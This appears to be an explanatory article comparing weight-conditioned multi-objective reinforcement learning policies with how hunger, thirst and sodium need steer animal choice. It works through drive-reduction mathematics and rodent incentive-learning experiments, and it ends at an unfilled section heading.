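# Weight-conditioned policies compared with hunger, thirst and other motivational states

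## What is being compared

A weight-conditioned policy is a decision rule that an artificial agent learns once and a user can then steer by changing a short list of numbers. Each number sets the importance of one goal, such as getting food, getting water, moving fast or saving fuel. When the numbers change, the agent acts differently without further training. Hunger and thirst have a similar effect on animals. A rat that has gone a day without water heads for the bottle instead of the food pellets, without having to learn anything new about either. Researchers in both machine learning and neuroscience have noticed the resemblance, and some have built models on it.

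### Agents, rewards and weights

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step it observes a state (where it is, what is in front of it), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives a probability to each available action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, usually with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. A value function estimates this long-run total from a given state onwards, assuming the agent follows a given policy. Many methods learn this estimate for each action, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

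A single reward number per step suits many tasks poorly. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, which must limit travel time and fuel use while staying safe. For such tasks a designer can use a vector reward, which has one number per goal. The value function is then also a vector, with one expected total reward for food, for example, and another for water.

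A vector of values isn't enough to choose between options, because one option may offer more food and another more water. The agent also needs a way to trade one goal off against another. The simplest and most common way is a weight vector, w, with one number per goal, usually non-negative and summing to one. The agent multiplies each component of an option's value by its weight and adds the results, which gives each option a single score.

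An ordinary policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s. A weight-conditioned policy, π(a|s,w), also takes the weight vector w as an input. Many researchers call it preference-conditioned. It is trained on many different weight vectors. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained agent as able to adapt to new weights without retraining, even if they change in the middle of a task.

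Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left is worth 8 units of food and 2 of water. Going right is worth 3 of food and 9 of water. With weights of 0.8 for food and 0.2 for water, the sums are:

- left: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8
- right: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2

The agent goes left. With the weights swapped to (0.2, 0.8), left falls to 3.2 and right rises to 7.8, so it goes right. If the food weight is f and the water weight is 1 − f, left is worth 2 + 6f and right is worth 9 − 6f. The choice flips where these are equal, which is when 12f = 7. That is a food weight of 7/12, or about 0.58, where both score 5.5.

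Only the relative weights change, while the agent's estimates of what lies in each direction stay the same. The weights can vary smoothly, but the behaviour can't, because every food weight above 7/12 produces the same left turn.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, describe a slightly richer case, a guinea pig that can reach one of four stashes per run of a maze. Measured in hay and carrot, the stashes are worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The pure hay is best for a guinea pig with a hay weight above 0.6, and the pure carrot is best for one with a hay weight below 0.4. In between, the third stash is best. The fourth is not the best choice under any weights. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm finds the best policies for all possible weights together, so the agent can adapt to new weights without relearning. However, their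 weights represent taste, which is not much like hunger. One guinea pig, Chester, likes only hay, and still likes only hay after eating it.

### Thirst as a motivational state

The body holds some internal quantities near a target. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "regulated variable" only for a quantity that the body both senses and acts to keep within a limited range. Blood pressure is a regulated variable, but heart rate is not, because the nervous system changes it to control blood pressure and no sensor measures it directly. The target value is called the setpoint, although it is often a range and can shift, as the target for body temperature does in a fever.

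For thirst, the main regulated variable is plasma osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, which rises when an animal loses water or eats salt. Thirst helps keep it within limits of 1–2%, according to the review *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* (Szczepanska-Sadowska, 2025). *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality* (Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery, 2018) uses 12 trials with 167 people to estimate that thirst begins at about 285 milliosmoles per kilogram.

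An animal has several regulated variables, and more than one can be away from its setpoint at once. Drive combines these deviations into a single measure. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) represent the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension per regulated variable, and drive as that point's distance from the setpoint. They define reward as a reduction in drive, which is the defining feature of homeostatic reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a drink is very rewarding to a dehydrated animal and barely rewarding, if at all, to one that has just drunk its fill.

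Drive combines the body's shortfalls into one quantity. Hunger and thirst are more specific. Each is a motivational state, an internal condition that changes which outcomes an animal pursues and how hard it pursues them. An animal with both food and water in reach might eat at first, then an hour later, after some exertion in the heat, ignore the food and go to the water. Its blood has become more concentrated, but the food and water are where they were, and the animal has learned nothing new about either.

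*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) reports an overnight version of this in the laboratory. Eleven mice learned that one tone meant food was available at one port and another meant water was available at a second port. After a night without food, the mice earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they earned it on 28% of food trials and 70% of water trials. The thirsty mice also moved faster for water, taking a median of 1.9 seconds to reach the water port and 2.9 seconds to reach the food port.

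The change can come much faster than overnight. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) let hungry mice choose between a food spout and a water spout, and used light to activate thirst neurons in ten-second bursts. The mice tended to switch from food to water, but not on every burst. The agent at the fork, if it always takes the higher-scoring option, turns at 7/12 every time.

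### The likeness, stated exactly

With both weight-conditioned policies and motivational states such as hunger, choice depends on the outside situation and a separate signal. Changing that signal changes choice at once, without relearning, while the situation stays the same. The comparison is initially limited to these similarities. It doesn't cover the fact that hunger also builds up over time, feels unpleasant and goes away with eating.

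The most explicit version comes from Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, who distinguish an animal's physiological state, such as its thirst, from its environmental state, such as its location. In their model the animal learns one value function for food and another for water, and combines them according to present need:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x)

Here x is the environmental state, V₁ and V₂ are the learned values for food and water, and m₁ and m₂ are the current levels of hunger and thirst. With hunger at 0.8 and thirst at 0.2, this is the sum from the fork. In this model the animal stores the two values separately, so when its hunger or thirst changes, it only has to add them up with different weights and doesn't need to relearn anything. If it had stored only a single total value for each place, it would have to visit those places again in its new condition to find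 out what they were now worth.

*Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that is even closer to π(a|s,w). Its inputs are the agent's position and a vector of motivations, and the reward is the sum of what the agent finds, weighted by those motivations. The same trained network produces different behavior when the motivations change.

However, weights usually sum to one, while levels of hunger and thirst need not. A normalised weight vector records only the balance between goals, so an animal that is slightly hungry and slightly thirsty gets the same vector, (0.5, 0.5), as one that is very hungry and very thirsty. This is enough to determine which way the animal turns at a fork, but not how hard it will work, which motivational states also affect. Motivations can also change sign. Rats normally avoid very salty food but seek it out when short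 of sodium, and Shuvaev and colleagues represent this as a motivation for salt that ranges from −1 to +1.

### Where the comparison came from

Richman and colleagues trace the underlying puzzle to Aristotle, who asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the problem became known as Buridan's ass. In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari used a hungry donkey between two plates of food as an example of a problem with several criteria. They ranked outcomes by a fixed ordering, so the donkey's priorities could not change.

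In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) let priorities vary over time and expressed them as numeric weights. There are infinitely many weight vectors, but a small number of policies may cover them well. Their agent therefore stores the policies it has learned, picks a suitable one when the weights change, and improves it. They tested the method on a version of Buridan's ass and on routing traffic through a network. Abels and colleagues replaced the store of policies with a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. They tested it on a simulated mine cart, using weights that stood for the prices of two ores and the cost of fuel. They used a rise in the price of fuel, not appetite, to explain why weights might change.

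The neuroscience work has separate origins. Keramati and Gutkin built on drive-reduction theory, a twentieth-century school of psychology which held that outcomes are rewarding largely because they meet bodily needs. Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to model how motivation works in the brain, and they note that earlier multi-objective work sought computational flexibility rather than a model of the brain. Millidge and colleagues, however, explicitly borrowed the idea of separate value functions from multi-objective reinforcement learning and used it to explain how dopamine neurons might serve several needs.

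Recent machine learning papers have also borrowed from descriptions of motivation and emotion. Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, use the example of a person in a queue who loses patience as they get hungrier to introduce an algorithm for shifting weights. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, train a second network to set the weights and call its output an emotional preference, but they disclaim any suggestion that the system feels something.

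### Three open questions

Motivational states and weight-conditioned policies can both be written as weighted sums, but brains may work differently, and a trained network's behaviour may match its weights less closely than the formula implies. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changing the weights changes behaviour in the intended direction. They point out that an agent can score well on the standard measures even if the weights have no effect on its behaviour.

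Most weight-conditioned agents run on external weights, which a user, a designer or a sampling procedure sets and which the agent's own conduct doesn't affect. An agent with a water weight of 0.8 can collect water all day without changing that weight, whereas an animal's thirst falls when it drinks. Liu and colleagues complain that existing methods mostly address how to act under a given preference and leave open when one goal should take priority over another. Cao and colleagues also object to assuming that preferences are given, and their agent infers its weights from its recent history. Cruise control, an example from Modell and colleagues, is an in-between case because it regulates the car's speed but the driver picks the setpoint.

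It is unclear whether a weight-conditioned policy is flexible or only has an adjustable parameter. The agent at the fork has two behaviours and the guinea pig has three worth having, and the weights select among them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), a survey of the field's methods, describes the network of Abels and colleagues in much the same way, as many policies in one structure with a weight vector added to the input. On that description, changing w selects among behaviours that training has already fixed. Hunger may not do more than this, since a hungry rat also draws on things it learned earlier.

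The answers matter to consciousness researchers because one proposed indicator of consciousness in AI systems is agency that responds flexibly to competing goals, and a weight-conditioned policy seems to fit that description. If an extra input that someone else sets is enough to meet the indicator, then either many simple agents meet it or it needs a stricter interpretation.

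## What the mathematics shows

Millidge and colleagues' formula for hunger and thirst takes the two levels of need as given. Keramati and Gutkin instead derive the value of food or water from the condition of the body. Their model lets one calculate which weight vector corresponds to a given state of need, and where that correspondence fails.

### Drive and reward

The model describes the internal state as H = (h₁, …, h_N), with one number per regulated variable, and the setpoint as H*. Drive is

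D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ )^(1/m)

In words, take each variable's distance from its setpoint, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. If n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. An outcome K, such as a meal, moves the internal state from H to H + K. Its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents are modelling choices. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because animals in the model then behave roughly as real ones do. When n is larger than m, drive rises more steeply the further a variable is from its setpoint, so the same mouthful is worth more to a hungrier animal. When m is larger than 1, the needs interfere with each other, and severe thirst makes food worth less. With m = 1, each need would contribute a separate term, and thirst would not affect the worth of food. The review *Linking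 Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the looser requirement that drive should be lowest at the setpoint.

### Why collecting reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy that collects the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted sum of drive lowest. Discounting means multiplying the reward or drive t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

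The proof is short. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its starting drive. The second bracket is the discounted sum of drive, and it is subtracted, so reducing it increases the total reward.

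Without discounting, γ is 1, so the factor (1 − γ) is zero and the equivalence disappears. Every path that ends at the setpoint then earns exactly D₀, however high the drive rises along the way. Suppose two animals start with a drive of 10 and reach 0 two steps later, one by way of 4 and the other by way of 14. Undiscounted, both earn 10. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6 and the second earns −4 + 0.9 × 14 = 8.6. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to discount, since an animal that didn't could always regain the reward lost on a dangerous detour by returning to its setpoint. They also predict that an animal with two things to consume, one that brings it nearer its setpoint and one that takes it further away, will start with the first.

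The theorem is correct, but it holds for any drive function that is zero at the setpoint, so it does not support one choice of exponents over another. It also concerns a discounted sum, which gives little weight to distant disasters. At γ = 0.9, a drive 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% of its size.

The result also requires that the agent estimate its intake correctly on average. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that taste supplies this estimate, and they model very palatable food by adding a constant bonus T to the reward. For one regulated variable and a squared drive, they show that the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K, where K is the amount a mouthful supplies. If a mouthful supplies 1 unit and the bonus is 4, the agent behaves as though its setpoint were 2 units higher. In their simulation, an agent that starts from a deficit settles above its real setpoint.

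### From a state of need to a weight vector

For a small outcome, the fall in drive is close to the slope of the drive function times the size of the outcome. Keramati and Gutkin write this as

r(H, K) ≈ −∇D(H)·K

The gradient, ∇D(H), lists the slope of drive with respect to each regulated variable. When a variable is below its setpoint, raising it lowers drive, so the slope is negative and the minus sign in front of the gradient makes the reward positive. The approximation relates the model to older ones, in which reward was a constant multiplied by the level of deprivation.

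A further step, which is not in their paper, leads to weight-conditioned policies. K has one number per need, so it can serve as a vector reward, and a weight-conditioned agent would score it as w·K. This matches the approximation if

w = −∇D(H)

An internal state therefore implies a weight vector, at least for small outcomes. If n = 4, m = 2, the hunger deficit is x and the thirst deficit is y, then drive is D = √(x⁴ + y⁴), the weight on food is 2x³/D and the weight on water is 2y³/D. With a hunger deficit of 3 and a thirst deficit of 1, D is √82 ≈ 9.06, so the weight on food is 54/9.06 ≈ 5.96 and that on water is 2/9.06 ≈ 0.22.

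The hunger deficit is three times the thirst deficit, but food gets 27 times as much weight as water. In Millidge and colleagues' sum, the weights are the levels of need themselves, so food would get only three times as much. The resemblance between needs and weights therefore doesn't determine how to calculate a weight from a need.

Now let the animal eat one unit at a time, while its thirst deficit stays at 1.

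| Hunger deficit | Weight on food | Weight on water | The two weights scaled to sum to one | Exact worth of the next unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 0.22 | 0.96 and 0.04 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 0.49 | 0.89 and 0.11 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 and 1 | −0.41 |

The weight on water goes up ninefold although the animal is no thirstier, because its hunger had been keeping that weight down. Thirst also lowers the worth of food. If the hunger deficit stays at 3 and the thirst deficit rises from 1 to 3, the exact worth of a unit of food drops from 4.93 to 2.88.

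The weights are slopes, and a unit of food is large enough here for the slope to change during the meal, so the first unit is worth 4.93 rather than 5.96. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, give a version with a single need in which the error is easy to see. They measure how undesirable a state is by half the squared distance from the setpoint. At a deficit of x, an outcome of size r is then worth exactly xr − r²/2. The approximation is xr, with the deficit as the weight. It leaves out r²/2, which is negligible when the outcome is small but grows with the square of its size.

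### What ordinary weights leave out

The weights in −∇D(H) can have any size and either sign. Ordinary weight vectors, which are usually non-negative and sum to one, give only the relative importance of the goals, and an agent that receives them can misjudge whether a goal is worth pursuing.

Doubling both deficits in the example, from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, also doubles the implied weights, to about 11.9 and 0.44. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are still 0.96 and 0.04. If walking to the food is as bad as an 8-unit increase in drive, the animal with the smaller deficits should stay where it is, because a unit of food is worth only 4.93 to it. The animal with the larger deficits should go, because a unit of food is worth 10.90 to it. A policy that receives only (0.96, 0.04) must treat both animals the same way.

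A designer can repair this by giving drawbacks a separate weight. Van Swieten and Bogacz's model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in selecting actions, has this form. A dopamine signal d, between 0 and 1, multiplies the benefits of an action, and 1 − d multiplies its drawbacks. The weights sum to one but still reflect how severe the need is, because a deficit of x corresponds to d = x/(1 + x). A deficit of 1 gives benefits and drawbacks equal weight, a deficit of 3 gives benefits a weight of 0.75, and in extreme need drawbacks have almost no weight.

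A change of sign is harder to represent. In the last row of the table, the animal is no longer hungry and another unit of food would harm it. One unit past the setpoint, the implied weight on food is −1.41. If weights must be non-negative, the food weight can only fall to zero. An agent with that weight is indifferent to food, so it would still eat whatever lay in its path. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) applies the same drive function to salt, which changes from a reward to a punishment once sodium passes its setpoint.

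Any fixed set of weights, negative ones included, also gives the wrong value for large outcomes. For the animal with deficits of 3 and 1, six units of food at once are worth nothing, because they carry it from 3 below the setpoint to 3 above. A weighted sum values them at about 35.8, six times its value for one unit. Three units are worth the most, at 8.06. The same curvature makes the animal cautious. One unit for certain is worth 4.93, while a coin toss between two units and none is worth 3.82 on average. A weighted sum gives both options the same value. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing which kind of reward the brain computes by offering larger and larger portions to a slightly deprived animal. A linear reward should keep rising with portion size, whereas a drive-based one should rise and then fall.

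A weighted sum can sometimes represent a need, but how much it can express depends heavily on what the designer puts in the reward vector. In van Swieten and Bogacz's exact formula, xr − r²/2, only the first term depends on the deficit, x. A designer could add r²/2 to the reward vector as a second component with a constant weight of −1. The weighted sum would then be exact for that one need, provided that x is updated after each meal. Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines several needs under a root, and two terms are not enough to reproduce it.

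### Weights that hold still and weights that move

The two also differ over a series of choices. Eating changes H and therefore the weights, but the usual training method for weight-conditioned policies assumes that the weights stay fixed.

The assumption is visible in the Bellman equation, which breaks the value of an action into its immediate reward and the discounted value of what the agent can do next. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, give one for policies that take a weight vector. Multiplying through by w, so that values become single numbers, gives

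Q(s, a, w) = w·r(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b, w) ]

Here s′ is the next state, b is the next action and E is an average over possible outcomes. The same w appears on both sides, so if w stands for hunger, the agent plans as if eating won't make it less hungry. Yang and colleagues' algorithm can draw on solutions found under other weight vectors, but it still scores them all with the current one. Abels and colleagues let the weights change over time, but their learning target also uses the same weights for the next step as for the current one.

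For an agent with needs, the equation becomes

Q(s, a, w) = w·r(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b, w′) ]

where w′ is the weight vector implied by the new internal state, H + K, and so depends on the action just taken. (For large outcomes, the exact fall in drive should replace w·r.) The Four Demands task of Shuvaev and colleagues, in which meeting a need lowers it, is of this kind.

A policy that is optimal for the first equation can do badly in the second. Suppose an agent starts out hungry, with weights of (1, 0) for food and water, and any meal turns them to (0, 1). It has to choose between two roads, with no way across from one to the other. The left road has 1 unit of food and then 1 more. The right road has 0.8 units of food and then 1 unit of water. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

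- weights held still: left 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, right 0.8 + 0 = 0.8
- weights that change with the meal: left 1 + 0 = 1, right 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7

An agent that learned from the first equation goes left. Giving it the new weights after its first meal doesn't help, because by then only water counts and there is none on that road. The agent does worse because it commits to a road before its weights change. If food and water were a step apart, it could change course as soon as its weights changed, and learning from the wrong equation would do little harm.

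The agent would take the right-hand road if it were given the weights (0, 1) at the start, since the left road is worth nothing under those weights. Liu and colleagues' second network supplies weights to a weight-conditioned agent that no longer learns, and the network earns reward only for survival. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the pair can fall short of the best possible policy. The bound depends on how closely the weight-conditioned agent's repertoire can reproduce that policy, and it shrinks to zero if the match is exact. Choosing the weights well can therefore compensate for short-sighted planning, as long as some choice of weights produces the correct behaviour. But the weights then no longer measure present need, because the best weights for the agent at the start are those of a thirsty agent, even though it isn't thirsty.

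### When training on fixed weights is good enough

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a policy that learned under fixed weights succeeds once the weights begin to vary. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region indefinitely, but it must leave the base after every visit.

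No fixed weights produce this behaviour. If the base has a weight of 1 and both regions have lower weights, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If one region has a weight above 1 and above the other's, the agent goes there and never leaves. If both regions have a weight of exactly 1, every policy scores the same. The behaviour can be produced simply by tossing a coin between the two available moves at every step, but the weights can't single out that policy.

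Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the weights change. A region's weight rises while the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough, though never below zero. They describe the weight as a memory of the deficit, which makes it much like hunger, except that a surplus does no harm. The weights stay fixed while the policy is learned and change only when it runs. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and that its performance on the remaining goal comes within a margin of the best possible. The margin shrinks as the weight adjustments get smaller. In a test with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The agent solves the two-region problem by switching between policies, none of which solves it alone.

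The guarantee is compatible with the two-road example because it concerns averages over unlimited time. Its main version also assumes that the agent's record under each setting of the weights is representative of the policy's general performance. Over unlimited time, a wrong turn wastes only a few steps out of a great many. An animal, however, can't make up for a week without water by drinking twice as much the week after. Training on fixed weights is adequate when needs change slowly and mistakes are easy to reverse. Otherwise, the agent has to learn how its own actions will change what it needs.

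Some researchers let the weights change for reasons outside the agent's control. In *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023) include the way preferences evolve in the learning problem and treat unchanging preferences as a limiting case. In *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion*, an imaginary opponent alters the weights step by step and is penalized for abrupt changes. Such agents can prepare for a change of priorities that comes from an opponent or a market, but this is different from knowing that one's own action will change them, as when a drink ends thirst.

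### Needs as part of the state

An agent with needs has to know what it has already consumed, whereas an agent with fixed weights doesn't, because its past rewards add the same amount to the score of every option and so don't affect its choice. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, illustrate the difference with an agent that has two goals and is scored on the lower of its two reward totals. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). If it knows what it received first, it picks the other and always scores 4, but if it knows only where it is, it guesses wrong half the time and averages 2.

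Drive works in the same way. The internal state H is the starting state plus everything the body has gained and lost since, and drive is a non-linear function of that total. Vamplew and Foale conclude that any agent whose choices depend on a running total must keep receiving its rewards, or an estimate of them, after training ends, even if it never learns anything more. A robot with fixed weights can work without its training instruments after that point, but a robot of this kind needs them permanently, much as an animal needs the sensors that track its blood.

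The mathematics also shows that an agent that can't observe its rewards should plan differently from the start. An extended version of the example adds a second route that always yields (3, 3). An agent that can observe its rewards should ignore this route and score 4, but one that can't should take it, because a guaranteed 3 is better than an average of 2.

The usual solution is to include the running total in the state. Keramati and Gutkin's agents learn over internal and external states together. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) treats this as a requirement for homeostatic agents, and mentions a simpler variant that includes only the strongest drive. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), each agent observes its own internal condition and its surroundings, and in one version of the experiment it also observes its partner's condition.

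Once H is part of the state, an agent with needs has a policy of the form π(a|s, H), which has the same structure as π(a|s, w). A programmer could convert H to w with the gradient formula before passing it to the policy, or could treat w as a part of the state that never changes. The form of the input therefore can't show whether it is a need or a weight.

The difference lies in what happens to the weights after the agent acts, and in whether training took that into account. What happens to the weights isn't a property of the trained network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' policy takes the same kind of input whether a person sets the weights once or a rule raises them after every shortfall.

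## What hunger and thirst do in animal experiments

If an animal's choices follow a weighted sum, they should change as soon as its needs change, even if it has never been in the new condition before. Researchers test this by changing what a rat or mouse lacks and watching what it does before it has tasted anything in the new state. Rats that suddenly run short of salt change their behavior at once, but rats pressing a lever for food or drink usually don't.

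### An instant appetite for salt

Laboratory rats get enough salt all their lives, so a shortage is new to them. Robinson and Berridge (2013) made use of this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They taught 12 rats that a metal lever would slide out of the wall, with a sound, just before a tube squirted salt solution into their mouths. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

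One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever stayed the same, and they still ignored the third lever. Tasting the salt later that day didn't make its lever more attractive. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever without having tasted the strong solution again.

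Several groups have also found this effect in experiments without levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments in which rats drank a bitter or sour liquid mixed with salt. Once the rats were short of sodium, they sought out the bitter or sour liquid even when it contained no salt.

A weight input would reproduce this if the agent has stored the amount of sodium that the lever predicts. If that amount is 1 unit, a weight of −1 makes the lever repellent and a weight of +1 makes it attractive, which is how Shuvaev and colleagues represent salt appetite. A weight input would not reproduce it if the agent has instead stored its past dislike of the lever as a value of −1, because no positive weight can make the lever attractive, and a larger weight makes it more repellent.

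Robinson and Berridge's own model avoids this problem by adding the natural logarithm of a state factor, κ, to the learned value instead of multiplying the value by κ. In the state the rat trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If κ rises to 20, a learned value of −1 becomes about −1 + 3 = 2. They suggest that the rat remembers the salty sensation that follows the lever, and that its brain recalculates the value of saltiness.

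It also matters that the shortage was new to the rats. An agent that multiplies and adds can handle a weight it has never received before, but a neural network that takes the weight as an extra input and has only received −1 has had no training that would teach it what +1 means. The rats also had no chance to learn what salt is worth during a shortage. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, concludes that the link between salt shortage and salt's value must be part of the innate wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

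Dopamine neurons change their response to salt in the same direction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of a salty solution normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks of activity larger than those the researchers had seen with sugar.

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) reproduce both the behaviour and the dopamine signals with agents that regulate only their sodium level. An agent's reward is the fall in drive that it expects from a taste. The model represents the dopamine signal as the difference between this reward and the one the agent had learned to expect. This difference grows with deprivation and shrinks as sodium recovers.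 The researchers tuned the agents to match one result from rats, which take only about a tenth of their fluid from a potassium solution when they can have sodium instead.

The agents also chose lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, as real rats do, even though lithium does nothing for a sodium shortage. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers assumed that an inexperienced animal expects the same benefit from both salts. But the lithium result does show that a weight would have to multiply a forecast based on taste, which can be wrong, rather than the sodium that reaches the body, since lithium chloride supplies none.

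### Lever pressing that waits for a taste

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have argued that an animal often has to eat a food in a particular motivational state to learn what the food is worth in that state. They call this incentive learning. In an experiment Balleine published in 1992, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had earlier eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Balleine then let some of the rats eat freely before a test in which the lever delivered nothing. These full rats pressed less than hungry rats only if they had that earlier experience with the pellets. Otherwise, they pressed as fast as hungry rats.

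Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, used the same design to study thirst in 32 rats. Each rat first had three sessions with a flavoured sugar or starch solution, either after 22.5 hours without water or with water freely available. While thirsty, all the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution. Half of them could drink as much water as they liked before a 30-minute test, during which the lever produced nothing.

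| State when first tasting the solution | State at the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| not thirsty | not thirsty | 40% |
| thirsty | not thirsty | 107% |
| not thirsty | thirsty | 66% |
| thirsty | thirsty | 53% |

The rats at 107% had drunk their fill but pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats, though the apparent excess wasn't statistically reliable. When the lever began to work again, both groups of sated rats pressed less, relative to their own training rates, than the thirsty rats did, which shows that the solution was worth less to the sated rats.

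In another experiment, 24 rats learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tasted one of the solutions while thirsty and the other while sated. When the researchers tested them sated, the rats made less use of the action that had earned the solution they had tasted while sated. A general loss of energy would have reduced both actions equally, so the rats must have known which action led to which drink.

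The effect also appears when animals become thirstier. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained 28 rats with water freely available and then made half of them thirsty. Thirst increased pressing only in the rats that had tasted the solution while thirsty.

Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, found the same in mice working for sugar water. Mice that trained after two hours without food and then went 16 hours without it sought the sugar more only if they had already drunk it in the hungrier state. Time in the training box without sugar did not have this effect. Mice that went from 16 hours to two pressed the lever less after tasting the sugar in the less hungry state.

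Baltz and colleagues also reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while the mice tasted the sugar. The mice still licked in a way that matched their hunger, but the taste no longer affected how they later pressed the lever. Hunger therefore seems to directly change how good the sugar tastes, while the decision to press relies on a stored value that the animal has to update.

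The finding is well established, and the review *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) still uses Balleine's experiment to show that animals learn in which states an outcome is desirable. But it doesn't always hold. Thirsty rats that learned to earn sugar water with one action and salt water with another favoured the sugar as soon as they were hungry instead of thirsty. After long training, a brief taste in the new state may also be too little to change a rat's pressing.

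A weight-conditioned policy that works as intended responds to a change in hunger immediately, unlike Balleine's rats. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and 2 to a full one. A weighted sum drops to 2 as soon as the rat is full, but the real rat presses the lever as though the pellet were still worth 10 until it has eaten pellets on a full stomach. A network trained only on hungry weights might make the same mistake, because its training would not have taught it to respond to any others.

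The rats' remedy wouldn't work for that network, however. Lopez and colleagues' rats tasted the solution before they had ever seen the lever, and they never pressed the lever while sated until the test. A network that learns only from the results of its own presses cannot connect the taste with the lever. The rats could connect them because they knew what the lever produced and, separately, what that product was worth in each state. Such knowledge is closer to a table with an entry for each product in each state than to one hunger weight that applies to every food.

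### Why the salt lever and the food lever differ

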